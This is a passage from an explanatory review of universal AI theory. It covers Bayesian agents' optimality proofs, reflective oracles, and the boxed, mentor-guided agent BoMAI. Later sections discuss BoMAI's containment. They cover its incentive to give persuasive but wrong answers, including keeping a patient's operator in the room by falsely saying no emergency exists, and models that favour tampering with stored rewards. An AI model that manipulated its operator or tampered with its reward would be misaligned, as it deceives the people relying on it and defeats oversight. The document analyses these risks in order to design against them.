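| BayesExp | Weak | Any countable class | Finite-entropy prior; horizon that doesn't shrink and grows more slowly than t |
| Inq | Strong | Any countable class | Finite-entropy prior; bounded horizon |
| Optimistic agent | Exactly optimal after finitely many steps | Finite, deterministic | Geometric discounting |
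| Optimistic agent with threshold z | Gap goes to zero with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1) | Finite, with m random environments | Geometric discounting |
| Optimistic agent with a growing list | Weak | Countable, deterministic | Slowly growing budget; formal theorem covers only the next reward |
| AIQI | Strong, up to ε | Any class for which the grain of truth holds | Constant exploration; geometric or faster discounting |
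| Self-AIXI | Value in the mixture approaches AIXI's in expectation | Any countable class | Own policy in the policy class; sensible off-policy |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | Strong, up to ε | Any countable class | Own policy in the policy class; constant exploration; geometric discounting |

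## What must the model class, the prior and the discounting satisfy?

The most important assumption in these proofs is that the prior gives the true environment positive weight. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents.

### Why the truth needs a positive weight

Write μ for the true environment, w for its prior weight and ξ for the Bayes mixture. The mixture's probability for a history h is a sum with one term for each environment, and the true environment's term is w × μ(h). No term is negative, so

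ξ(h) ≥ w × μ(h).

Researchers call this inequality dominance. With w = 1/8, the mixture gives every history at least an eighth of its true probability. Its predictions therefore fall at most 3 bits short of perfect ones over the agent's whole life, as measured by log₂(μ(h)/ξ(h)). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this is why an agent whose prior favours simple environments learns them quickly.

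Dominance doesn't yet show that the agent keeps believing in the truth. For that, consider the ratio R = ξ(h)/μ(h), which starts at 1. The posterior weight of the true environment is w/R, so it can vanish only if R grows without bound. In the two-armed bandit, suppose A is true, A and B have equal weights, and the agent pulls the right arm. A win multiplies R by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, and a loss multiplies it by (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2. The expected value of R after the pull is

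2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 3/2 = 1.

The same calculation works at every step in any environment. The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is at most 1. R therefore behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c, so the posterior weight has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w/c. This holds for every c, so with probability 1 the weight stays above some positive level.

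The class has to be countable because no prior can give positive weight to uncountably many environments. Fewer than 10 environments can have weight above 1/10, fewer than 100 can have weight above 1/100, and so on, so one could list every environment with positive weight.

An agent could instead spread its belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin. If the coin is fair, the agent's prediction for the next toss still converges to 1/2, but the fair coin has weight zero, so dominance fails. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mixture assigns the history about 4% of its true probability. After 500,000 heads in a million tosses, it assigns about 0.13%. The mixture also assigns probability 0 to the event that the share of heads tends to exactly 1/2, which has probability 1 for a fair coin. The proof for Thompson sampling requires the mixture and the truth to agree about events like this.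 A weaker condition may be enough for an agent with a short horizon, but that would require a different proof.

Thompson sampling can settle on the wrong action if the model class does not contain the true environment. Suppose the agent considers only A and B, but the right arm pays with probability 0.6 and the left arm with probability 0.9. While the agent pulls the right arm, it wins more often than it loses, which favours A. After 1,000 pulls, the odds on A will have doubled about 600 times and halved about 400 times. The chance of drawing B shrinks so fast that the agent may never try the left arm again. With positive probability, it keeps pulling the right arm forever, earning on average 0.3 less per step than it would from the left arm, and becomes increasingly certain of A even though A is false.

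### Why information-seeking agents need finite entropy

An agent can have little to learn even if its model class is infinite. If the i-th environment has prior weight 1/(i(i+1)), the prior's entropy is about 2.95 bits, slightly less than the 3 bits for eight equally likely environments.

Other priors have infinite entropy. Suppose the agent can read a book with one yes-or-no fact per page and considers both answers to each question equally likely. It doesn't know the book's length, and gives a length of N pages probability 1/(N(N+1)). Each possible book is one environment, so the class is countable. The chance that the book has at least n pages is 1/n, so by reading for t steps the agent expects to learn at least

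1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t bits.

This is about 7.5 bits for 1,000 steps and 14.4 bits for a million, and it has no upper limit. A knowledge-seeking agent with an unlimited horizon couldn't choose between reading now and wasting 1,000 steps first, because both plans are expected to yield infinite information.

BayesExp and Inq compare experiments of finite length, so they can still choose between them. But the proofs for both agents use a finite information budget to limit exploration, so neither proof works if the budget is infinite, though the agents might still do well.

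The simplicity prior 2^(−K) has infinite entropy. This follows from the environments in which a button starts to work at step i, one for each i ≥ 2. Up to a constant factor, their weights 2^(−K) are at least as large as those in any computable list of weights with a finite sum, such as 1/(i(log₂ i)²). An environment adds its weight times log₂(1/weight) to the entropy, so the i-th one adds at least a constant times 1/(i log₂ i), and the sum of these terms is infinite.

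A slightly steeper prior, such as 2^(−1.1K), keeps the entropy finite. Each environment then adds at most about 6 × 2^(−K) to the entropy before the weights are rescaled, and the numbers 2^(−K) sum to at most 1. An environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/2048 of its weight instead of 1/1024. The steeper prior reduces the weight of complex environments more. If the true environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits, its weight falls by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰, and BayesExp's limit on bursts, which divides by that weight, grows accordingly.

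Thompson sampling doesn't need a prior with finite entropy, but the prior weights must sum to 1. The weights 2^(−K) sum to less than 1, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent using them would sometimes fail to draw an environment.

### Which discount functions allow optimal behaviour

Lattimore and Hutter prove their two main impossibility results with a trick like the one used to show AIXI getting stuck. They find an environment where an optimal agent must eventually stop making long explorations, and then change it so that one more long exploration would have led to more reward.

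With a discount of 0.9, a deterministic agent cannot be strongly optimal in both of the following environments. In the first, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. Three steps hold just over a quarter of the discount weight, so an agent that is about to play "down" three times in a row is at least 0.13 below the optimum. A strongly optimal agent can therefore do this only finitely often. The second environment is the same, except that after the last time the agent does this, three more "downs" in a row would unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never plays them, so it never discovers the reward. It gets at most 0.5, while unlocking the reward would be worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Inq avoids this problem because it never commits to three "downs" in advance, so its value stays high even if it explores forever.

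The second result says that under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Here the steps from t to 2t hold half of the remaining weight. Let "down" pay 1/4, and let the exploration be an unbroken run of "down" from some step t to step 2t. By the end of the run, the agent has spent half its life on it, and the average gap is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent can afford only finitely many such runs. The changed environment again rewards the next one, which would be worth

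1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8,

while the agent never gets more than 1/2. An environment could demand a thousand-step run under geometric discounting too, but the reward at the end would be worth almost nothing, so ignoring it would cost almost nothing.

A random policy can get around this example. Suppose the agent starts a run at step t with probability 1/t and then, at each step, abandons it with probability (ln ln t)/t. The average run takes up a vanishing share of the horizon, so the agent's value stays close to the optimum. But a run reaches its full length with probability about 1/ln t, and the sum of 1/(t ln t) diverges, so the agent completes infinitely many runs. This doesn't show that a random policy could handle every computable environment.

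For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. The agent keeps a list of the environments in the class and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions.

The agent only moves forward through the list and can't pass the true environment, so it eventually sticks with one model. Suppose acting on that model lost a noticeable amount of reward at a noticeable share of steps. Infinitely many bursts would then start at those steps, because the sum of 1/t over them diverges. The horizon is fixed and the bursts keep getting longer, so each late burst has some fixed chance of following the plan that is optimal in the true environment for a whole horizon. Eventually one would follow it, and the result would refute the model.

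On average, the bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps if the logarithm is natural. But with a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, they don't become as long as the 44-step horizon until around step 10¹⁹. With two actions, a burst of that length has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of following the right plan.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the construction to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than log t, a narrower range than BayesExp later covered. They also considered replacing discounting with a cap of 1 on an environment's total reward. With this cap, their impossibility results still hold but the positive result does not.

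### When the environment contains other agents

A Bayesian agent that considers the class of all computable environments is not itself computable, so an environment that contains a second such agent can fall outside that class.

Game theorists met this problem first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, each acting optimally given beliefs about the others' strategies. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this weight a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

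*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and then always defects. Whatever a player believes about an opponent from this class, some strategy in the class is a best response.

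Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. A player who suspects the opponent is playing tit-for-tat may want to try cooperating again after both have defected, and no strategy in the enlarged class does that. Adding the missing strategy would change the other player's beliefs and best response, and that best response might also be missing from the class.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

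If players predict one another by simulation, each simulation must contain another, without end. Players can instead ask a reflective oracle whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

The oracle's freedom to answer randomly in some cases prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed in that case. Some programs may run forever without output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program defines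 a complete environment.

Leike and colleagues show that the class of all programs with access to such an oracle contains its own Bayes mixture and optimal policies. To choose between actions worth 0.7 and 0.6, an agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions are worth the same, either answer leads to an optimal choice. The class therefore contains Bayesian agents that reason about the whole class, and environments in which several of them interact.

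The random answers also make equilibrium possible in games like matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A deterministic player would lose every round to an opponent who had learned to predict it, so two players who predict each other well can both play optimally only if they randomise.

Leike and colleagues also found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to its answers, though nobody can tell when a guess is final. Their proof covered programs that output bits, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to larger alphabets. Wyeth and colleagues also proved, as the earlier paper had not, that Bayesian players with a prior over this class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game known to the players.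 In matching pennies with geometric discounting and a discount factor close to 0, such players eventually choose roughly as if by coin toss.

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with dogmatic priors in matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. But under its prior, any departure from heads would end all reward, so it never plays tails. Thompson sampling avoids this problem, as its result for unknown games shows.

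Earlier impossibility theorems suggested that no large class could work. In one of them, Foster and Young add a small random number to each payoff, so exact ties between actions almost never happen. Players who maximise reward then stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so excludes payoffs with arbitrary real numbers added, and that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. Their solution therefore depends on ties that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs could break.

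All players must also use the same reflective oracle, although many exist. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for players in general, but more reasonable for an agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

### Agents that are part of their own world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its models are "universes", which contain both the agent and its environment. Action probabilities cancelled out of Bayes' rule for the earlier agents, but they don't here, so an agent's choice can be evidence about the rest of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an agent that cooperates has reason to expect the copy to cooperate too.

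These agents also need a grain of truth, because the true universe contains the agent and its predictions. The 2025 paper provides one with reflective oracles and also with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. This device answers questions about a single universal mixture instead of arbitrary programs, and it leaves out the probability of programs that never produce an output. But it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many questions each can ask per action, so they can plan only finitely many steps ahead.

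If the planning depth grows without bound and the calculation errors shrink to zero, these agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each acts almost optimally by its own beliefs and its experience agrees with those beliefs. This is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because the AIXI agent that stayed put because it wrongly expected harm would also meet these conditions.

The paper uses a construction based on dogmatic priors to prove that, with a fixed planning depth, the agents can fail to act optimally even by their own beliefs. The construction also covers Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. It therefore disproves the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes violate the condition their theorem requires.

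### What holds when no model is exactly right

A Bayesian's predictions can converge to the truth even if the true environment is not in the model class. It is enough that the mixture gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment, including events about the infinite future.

A weaker guarantee survives even when this fails. If the class contains a model ν with weight w(ν), dominance gives

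log₂(μ(h)/ξ(h)) ≤ log₂(μ(h)/ν(h)) + log₂(1/w(ν)).

The mixture's total prediction loss therefore exceeds that of any model in the class by at most a fixed number of bits. For the agent that pulled the right arm forever, model A predicted a win with probability 2/3 when the true probability was 0.6, an average loss of 0.014 bits per pull. If A has a prior weight of 1/2, the mixture's average loss over 1,000 pulls is at most 0.015 bits, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.07 in the predicted chance of winning. But the agent loses 0.3 in reward per step because it never learns about the left arm.

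Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict the whole history, including its own actions. No program in its model class can generate the actions it chooses, so Wyeth and Hutter ask what it can learn even from the worst possible sequence of actions.

A mixture that models actions and rewards jointly can fail in an environment where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some action sequences, the probability it gives to the observed rewards falls towards zero, because a model can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it predicts the rewards badly. AIXI's ordinary mixture, which takes the actions as given, would keep that probability above a fixed positive level.

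Rescaling the distribution so that the probabilities for the next symbol always sum to 1 removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns to predict every deterministic computable environment for any sequence of actions. They doubt that the result extends to random environments, but leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence of actions, which no program can compute.

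## How is it proved that an agent will match a human?

An agent needs accurate beliefs about only two policies to match a human mentor: the mentor's and its own. Matching the best possible policy would require accurate beliefs about every plan that might be best. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) acquires accurate beliefs about the mentor's policy and its own by sometimes letting the mentor take control. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) give the full proof in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, which extends their earlier paper on the agent.

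### How BoMAI works

BoMAI acts in episodes of m steps. Besides the mentor, it interacts with an operator, who reads its actions (short texts) and types in observations and rewards.

At the start of each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, the single world-model with the highest posterior probability.
2. It works out which policy would earn the most reward in that model by the end of the episode. Later episodes don't count.
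3. It calculates how much information it would expect to gain if the mentor controlled the whole episode.
4. It hands the episode to the mentor with probability min{1, η × expected information gain}, where η is a positive constant. Otherwise it follows its own policy until the episode ends.

The agent has a prior over world-models and another over the policies the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the world after every episode, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only after episodes that the mentor controlled. The information gain in step 3 covers both the world and the mentor.

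BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator, and opening the door ends the episode, so changing the outside world can't increase the reward it is trying to earn. If the prior penalises memory use heavily enough, BoMAI will probably come to plan only with world-models in which outside changes can't increase that reward. This is a separate safety theorem, and it depends on an assumption about how much memory different world-models need.

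The earlier example of the agent that stayed put forever shows how the mentor helps. That agent assigned 95% probability to a rival environment in which leaving was ruinous. Suppose BoMAI has the same beliefs and faces the same choice in ten-step episodes that always start in the same place. Staying earns 1 per episode, while leaving earns 10 in the true environment and 0 in the rival. BoMAI's MAP model is the rival, so it plans to stay, and it would learn nothing from doing so. With η = 1, the probability that BoMAI hands the first episode to the mentor depends on its beliefs about the mentor.

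| What BoMAI believes about the mentor | Expected information gain | Chance of handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves | 0.286 bits | 28.6% |
| Always leaves or always stays, equally likely | 1.14 bits | 100% |
| Leaves in a random 1% of episodes | 0.003 bits | 0.3% |
| Always stays | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent would learn one bit about the mentor and, half the time, 0.286 bits about the world.

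If the beliefs in the third row are correct, BoMAI takes about 35,000 episodes on average to see the mentor leave. BoMAI then leaves in every episode and earns 10 each time, while the mentor averages 1.09. In the last row, BoMAI never asks and earns 1 per episode forever, as much as the mentor.

An agent that planned on the Bayes mixture would leave without help once it assigned the true environment a probability above 10%. BoMAI ignores that environment until it becomes the most probable one, so BoMAI depends more on the mentor.

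### The mentor's share of the work shrinks

All four theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy have positive prior weight, and that both priors have finite entropy. The first theorem is that if we square the probability of handing each episode to the mentor and add up the squares, the expected total is finite.

Write p for the probability of handing over an episode and G for the expected information gain if the mentor controls it. By the agent's rule, p is at most ηG, so G is at least p/η. The mentor gets the episode with probability p, so the agent expects to gain at least

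p × G ≥ p²/η

from the episode as a whole. These gains can't add up to more than the entropy of the prior. The sum of p² is therefore at most η times the entropy, averaged over all the worlds and mentors that the agent considers possible. As with BayesExp, dividing by the prior weight of the truth gives a limit for the actual world and mentor:

expected sum of p² ≤ η × entropy / (weight of the mentor's policy × weight of the true environment).

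With η = 1, an entropy of 10 bits, and weights of 0.01 for the mentor and 0.001 for the environment, the limit is

10 / (0.01 × 0.001) = 1,000,000.

An episode with a probability of 0.1 or more uses up at least 0.01 of this, so there could be up to 100 million such episodes. The mentor would control about 10 million of them. If each lasted an hour, that would be more than 1,100 years of continuous work. The true number could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

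The length of an episode doesn't appear in this formula because BoMAI decides only once per episode. Inq has to choose to continue at every step, which is why its limit for ten-step expeditions was about 6 × 10³³.

Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem essentially means the expected probability in episode i falls faster than 1/√i. This is true if the probability falls steadily, but the theorem also allows occasional spikes. For example, the probability could be 1/k at episode 2ᵏ and zero in between. The squared probabilities would still have a finite sum, but at episode 2²⁰, about the millionth, the probability would be 0.05, whereas 1/√i is about 0.001.

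The theorem does limit the share of episodes that the mentor controls. In the first n episodes, the expected number that the mentor controls is at most the square root of the product of n and the limit on the sum. If that limit is one million, the mentor is expected to control at most 10% of the first 100 million episodes, 1% of the first 10 billion and 0.1% of the first trillion.

The mentor may never be able to leave altogether. If the probability p that the mentor controls episode i were 1/i, the squares of these probabilities would have a finite sum of about 1.64, but the mentor would still control infinitely many episodes. Only about 14 of those would be in the first million.

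Without a result like this, matching the mentor would be trivial, because an agent could defer to its mentor every time. Cohen and colleagues make this point in presenting Mentee, a similar agent without episodes. Because BoMAI defers less and less often, one mentor could in principle serve many copies of it. People satisfied with its performance could also dismiss the mentor, but they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

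### Accurate predictions about the mentor

The second theorem is that the MAP model's predictions about what would happen if the mentor took control converge to the truth with probability 1. This is not obvious, because the mentor takes control less and less often, so a model could be wrong about the mentor's episodes and still correctly predict almost everything that happens.

The proof shows that such an error would make the agent ask for help. Suppose that under the mentor's policy, the MAP model and the true environment assign probabilities that differ by ε to some possible course of the episode. Let z be the lowest posterior weight that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy ever have together. The argument from the previous section shows that z is positive with probability 1.

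At least one of the two models gives this course of events a probability of ε or more. The true environment combined with the mentor's policy has a weight of at least z, and so does the MAP model, because no model is more probable. The agent therefore gives this course of events a probability of at least zε.

If they happened, the agent would also learn something. Bayes' rule would change the ratio between the weights of the two models by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε), so at least one of the weights would have to move. Together, these facts imply that the expected information gain from a mentor episode is at least

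½ × z³ × ε × (1 − √(1 − ε))²,

measured with natural logarithms. If errors of size ε kept recurring, the probability of asking would therefore keep returning to some fixed positive level. The first theorem rules this out, so each size of error occurs only finitely often.

The guaranteed level is very low. If the truth has at least 10% of the posterior from some point on and the error is 0.1, the formula gives about 0.0000002 bits. With η = 1, the agent might then hand over only one episode in 5 million while the error lasts. The agent also can't use the formula to check its own accuracy, because it doesn't know z.

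### Accurate predictions about the agent's own plan

The third theorem gives the same result for the policy that BoMAI follows when it doesn't ask. This is easier to prove, because the agent follows that policy most of the time. Hutter proved in 2009 that the predictions of a MAP model converge to the truth if the truth has positive prior weight. BoMAI's MAP model therefore learns to predict the agent's overall behaviour and its results, including the chance that the mentor takes over.

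Once the probability of asking is below 1/2, the agent's own plan accounts for more than half of this behaviour, so any error about the plan causes an error at least half as large in the overall prediction. An error about the mentor can't cancel it out because, for a given course of events, both errors come from the same mistake about how the world responds to the same actions and therefore have the same sign.

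### Why the agent earns at least as much as the mentor

BoMAI picks the plan that earns the most reward in its MAP model. The mentor's policy is one of the options, so the model can't rate it above the agent's own plan. If the model is nearly right about both, then

true reward of own plan ≈ predicted reward of own plan ≥ predicted reward of mentor ≈ true reward of mentor.

For example, suppose the model predicts 7.0 for the agent's plan and 6.8 for the mentor, out of a possible 10, and each prediction is within 0.05 of the truth. The agent's plan then earns at least 6.95, and the mentor would earn at most 6.85. In the worst case, the two predictions are equal and the agent falls short of the mentor by 0.1. Episodes that the agent hands over to the mentor can't increase the shortfall, because the agent then earns whatever the mentor earns.

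The largest possible shortfall goes to zero as the errors do. This gives the fourth theorem, which is that with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward for an episode is at least the mentor's in the limit.

The second and third theorems limit the error for each possible course of an episode, and the sum of these errors must be small. With two actions and two possible responses, a ten-step episode can go in about a million ways. Because the episodes have a fixed length, this number doesn't grow as the agent gets older, so the total error still goes to zero.

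The proof doesn't require the model to be right about any other plan. Like an agent that acted only on the gloomy model in the three-armed bandit, BoMAI may never discover that its model underestimates a plan's value, unless the mentor tries that plan. So BoMAI can match its mentor without approaching the best possible policy.

### Other rules for when to ask

Like BayesExp, BoMAI explores to gain information, even if that information is useless. For example, it may let the mentor control an episode just to learn which greeting the mentor always uses.

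A later agent, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), defers when the mentor might earn more. It draws one world-model and one possible mentor policy at random from its posterior, and calculates how much that policy would earn in that model. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin. For example, if the estimate is 0.4, the result is 0.7 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's value is also at least the mentor's in the limit, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

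*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a simpler schedule, in which the agent follows a mentor at random times that become rarer, and also whenever the value it expects falls too low.

### What "human-level" means here

Cohen and colleagues call the fourth theorem "Human-Level Intelligence" because it holds whatever tasks the agent has to complete to earn reward. But the proof doesn't require the mentor to be human. In the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that BoMAI would eventually outperform whatever policy it used for exploration, but the theorem shows only that it will do at least as well.

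The mentor's policy must also depend only on the history that the agent can see. Suppose the operator thinks of a colour, red or blue, and rewards a correct guess. A mentor who has overheard the colour earns a reward of 1 per guess, while an agent that hasn't can average only 1/2. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the reward for saying "red" would depend on who said it, and no world-model in the class allows for that.

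The comparison also covers only one episode at a time, starting from the history the agent has reached. Suppose each episode is one season on a farm. Taking the whole harvest earns 10 but ruins the soil, so every later season earns at most 1. Saving some of the harvest as seed earns 8 and keeps the soil fertile. The mentor would save seed every season and earn 8 each time. Once BoMAI understands the farm, it takes the whole harvest, because it plans only for the current episode. After that it earns 1 per season, but so would the mentor on the same ruined soil, so the theorem still holds.

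*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions produce. If BoMAI ruined the soil in the first of 100 seasons, it would earn 109 in total and the mentor 800, so the agent would be 691 behind by this measure.

### The case for superhuman performance

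Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to earn far more than its mentor, though they call this speculation. They argue that the agent would make the best possible use of its observations, while no human comes close to learning everything they could from theirs. If the operator supplied enough relevant data about cancer, the agent's model would predict the effects of various treatments. The agent could then propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about cancer.

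The four theorems don't imply this. A new treatment is a plan that neither the agent nor the mentor has tried, so the theorems don't guarantee that the model is right about it. The argument works only if the model generalises from the data to untried plans. This is plausible if every simple model that fits the data makes similar predictions about treatments. But if the most probable model wrongly predicts that unfamiliar proposals will fail, the agent won't make any. It will then correct the error only if the mentor makes such a proposal or other evidence refutes the model.

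A commenter in the forum thread questioned whether the agent would be impressive for the amount of computation it used. The agent finds the best plan by searching through every sequence of actions. With two actions and 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences, and the commenter would bet on that many humans instead. Cohen replied that a practical version would use a more efficient search.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

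The theorems are about reward, which comes from an operator who judges the agent's answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the thread that this produces "answers that look good to a human" instead of answers that are actually good. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and has an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer.

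An agent could therefore earn more reward than its mentor while being worse at the task. Suppose an honest mentor answers 60% of the operator's questions correctly and the operator notices every mistake the mentor makes, so the mentor earns an average of 0.6 per question. If BoMAI learns to write a wrong but persuasive answer to every question, it earns 1 per question.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave the example of a patient who asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the agent correctly answers "yes", the operator leaves the room and the agent gets no reward for the rest of the episode. In a ten-step episode, a truthful answer at the first step would earn at most 1, while "no" could earn up to 10. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room. Cohen agreed that this was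 possible, but it wouldn't make the operator better at judging answers.

If manipulating the operator is easier than solving the problem, the agent may never solve it. Cohen agreed with a commenter who raised this, but expected manipulation to be fairly hard compared with other tasks. Cohen also suggested a second person who would watch the operator and could set the rewards to zero if anything looked suspicious.

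In their papers, Cohen and colleagues propose that operators learn from their mistakes. After hearing a proposal, operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument that it will fail, which would help them judge the next proposal better. Wei Dai replied that the agent would choose this answer, too, for how convincing it sounded, so the operators would need a third episode to check it, and so on. If every argument had two replies worth checking, ten rounds would produce 1,024 lines of argument. Cohen conceded that the number grows exponentially, but thought operators would get better at dismissing bad reasoning. By Cohen's account, he and Dai never fully agreed.

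The problem is smaller if a machine can check the answer. In Cohen's example, an agent proposes a sequence of amino acids, then an automated system makes the protein, measures one of its properties and sets the reward.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch a version that scores the agent on how well its answers help the operator predict events. The operator reads the agent's answer and then states a probability for some event. Once the outcome is known, the score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave it. In base 2, if an answer raises this probability from 50% to 90%, the score rises from −1 to −0.15. If a persuasive falsehood lowers it to 10%, the score falls to −3.3.

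This gives the agent a reason to be informative, but not necessarily about the question. In the thread, Cohen imagined asking an early version of this design how to cure cancer and getting a lesson in economics instead, because the operator had more to learn about economics. Cohen suggested fixing this by choosing prediction tasks related to the question.

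## How can models with bounded computation match a human?

In the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter asked Cohen how BoMAI could be sure to reach human level when its world-models have bounded computation time and a human is a computable function with no such bound. Cohen replied that the bound applies to each episode, so a model's total computation can grow in proportion to the agent's age. For example, a model limited to a million steps per episode can take a trillion steps over a million episodes.

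The commenter also wondered whether the infinite number of Turing machines explains this. It does in part, because the class contains models with every possible limit, and the true environment only has to stay within one of those limits.

The bound also doesn't apply to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues suggest the class of all computable functions for the mentor's policy. That class includes the policy of a mentor who rereads the record of every past episode before acting, even though this takes more work each time. But the operator's behaviour must fit within the bound, because the operator is part of the environment.

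### A step limit for every episode

In the paper's version of May 2019, each world-model is a Turing machine paired with a limit ℓ on its steps per episode. Every model also has the same slack of n extra steps, which it can use at any time in its life. The machine halts if its total number of steps exceeds

ℓ × (number of episodes) + n.

Once it has halted, it gives no probability to anything that happens next, so the next observation eliminates it.

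The slack allows for the extra steps a model may need in the first episode to set up its simulation. But if the slack is large, the prior does not separate slow models from fast ones at first. With a slack of a billion steps, for example, a model that needs a million steps per episode can run for 1,000 episodes under the lowest possible limit.

With a fixed number of fair coin tosses, a machine can't produce a probability of exactly 2/3, which is how often the better arm of the earlier bandit gives a reward. It can toss two coins, start again if both land tails, and count two of the other three outcomes as a reward, but there is no limit on how many tries this may take. Cohen and colleagues therefore exclude from the computation limit any step in which the machine only reads a random bit and changes its internal state.

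The prior weight of a model is proportional to a simplicity factor times β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. The simplicity factor depends on how many internal states the machine has. All machines with 20 states together get slightly less than a quarter of the weight of all those with 10. The factor β^ℓ penalises slow models, and a smaller β penalises them more.

### Why BoMAI penalises slow models

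The human-level theorem holds without this penalty. Cohen and colleagues added it for the safety theorem, because two models can make the same predictions and still lead to very different plans.

One model might predict the reward that the operator enters, while another predicts the number that the computer's memory will hold for that reward a year later. The two agree as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so ordinary experience can't distinguish them. But an agent that plans with the second model has a reason to get someone to tamper. The prior has to favour the first model, which is possible because the second needs extra computation to simulate another year of the outside world.

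A version of the second model could save that work and reuse it later if it had correctly predicted what would happen in between. The May 2019 design therefore includes a random draw after each episode to decide whether the operator must take a drug that erases all memory of the episode. A model that computes ahead has to predict the draw, and it wastes computation when the prediction is wrong. Cohen and colleagues cautiously assume that the model could still reuse 90% of the work after a wrong prediction. If both outcomes of the draw are equally likely, the model would then be slower in each episode by 2.5% of the computation needed between episodes.

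### How long the true model takes to catch up

Suppose the true environment takes 1,000,000 computation steps per episode, while a rival model takes only 1,000 but predicts slightly worse. On average, the evidence from each episode favours the true environment by 0.01 nats. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms, so 0.01 nats of evidence raises the odds by about 1%. A gap of this size could arise if, once per episode, the rival model gave a probability of 57% to something that happens half the time.

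With β = 0.999, each extra step in the limit costs about 0.001 nats. If the two machines are equally simple, the truth starts with a disadvantage of

999,000 × 0.0010005 = 999.5 nats.

It gains 0.01 nats on the rival per episode, so it overtakes the rival after about 100,000 episodes. The table shows what would happen if the same penalty applied again in every episode.

| Episodes | Evidence for the truth (nats) | Penalty applied once | Penalty applied in every episode |
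|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 999.5 | 999.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999.5 | 999,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 999.5 | about 100 million |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 999.5 | about 1 billion |

In the last column, the true model falls further behind in every episode. Wei Dai pointed out in the thread that BoMAI's penalty is fixed while the advantage in accuracy accumulates, so the most accurate model eventually overtakes the others for any positive β. With β = 0.99, the true model would need about a million episodes to do so, instead of 100,000.

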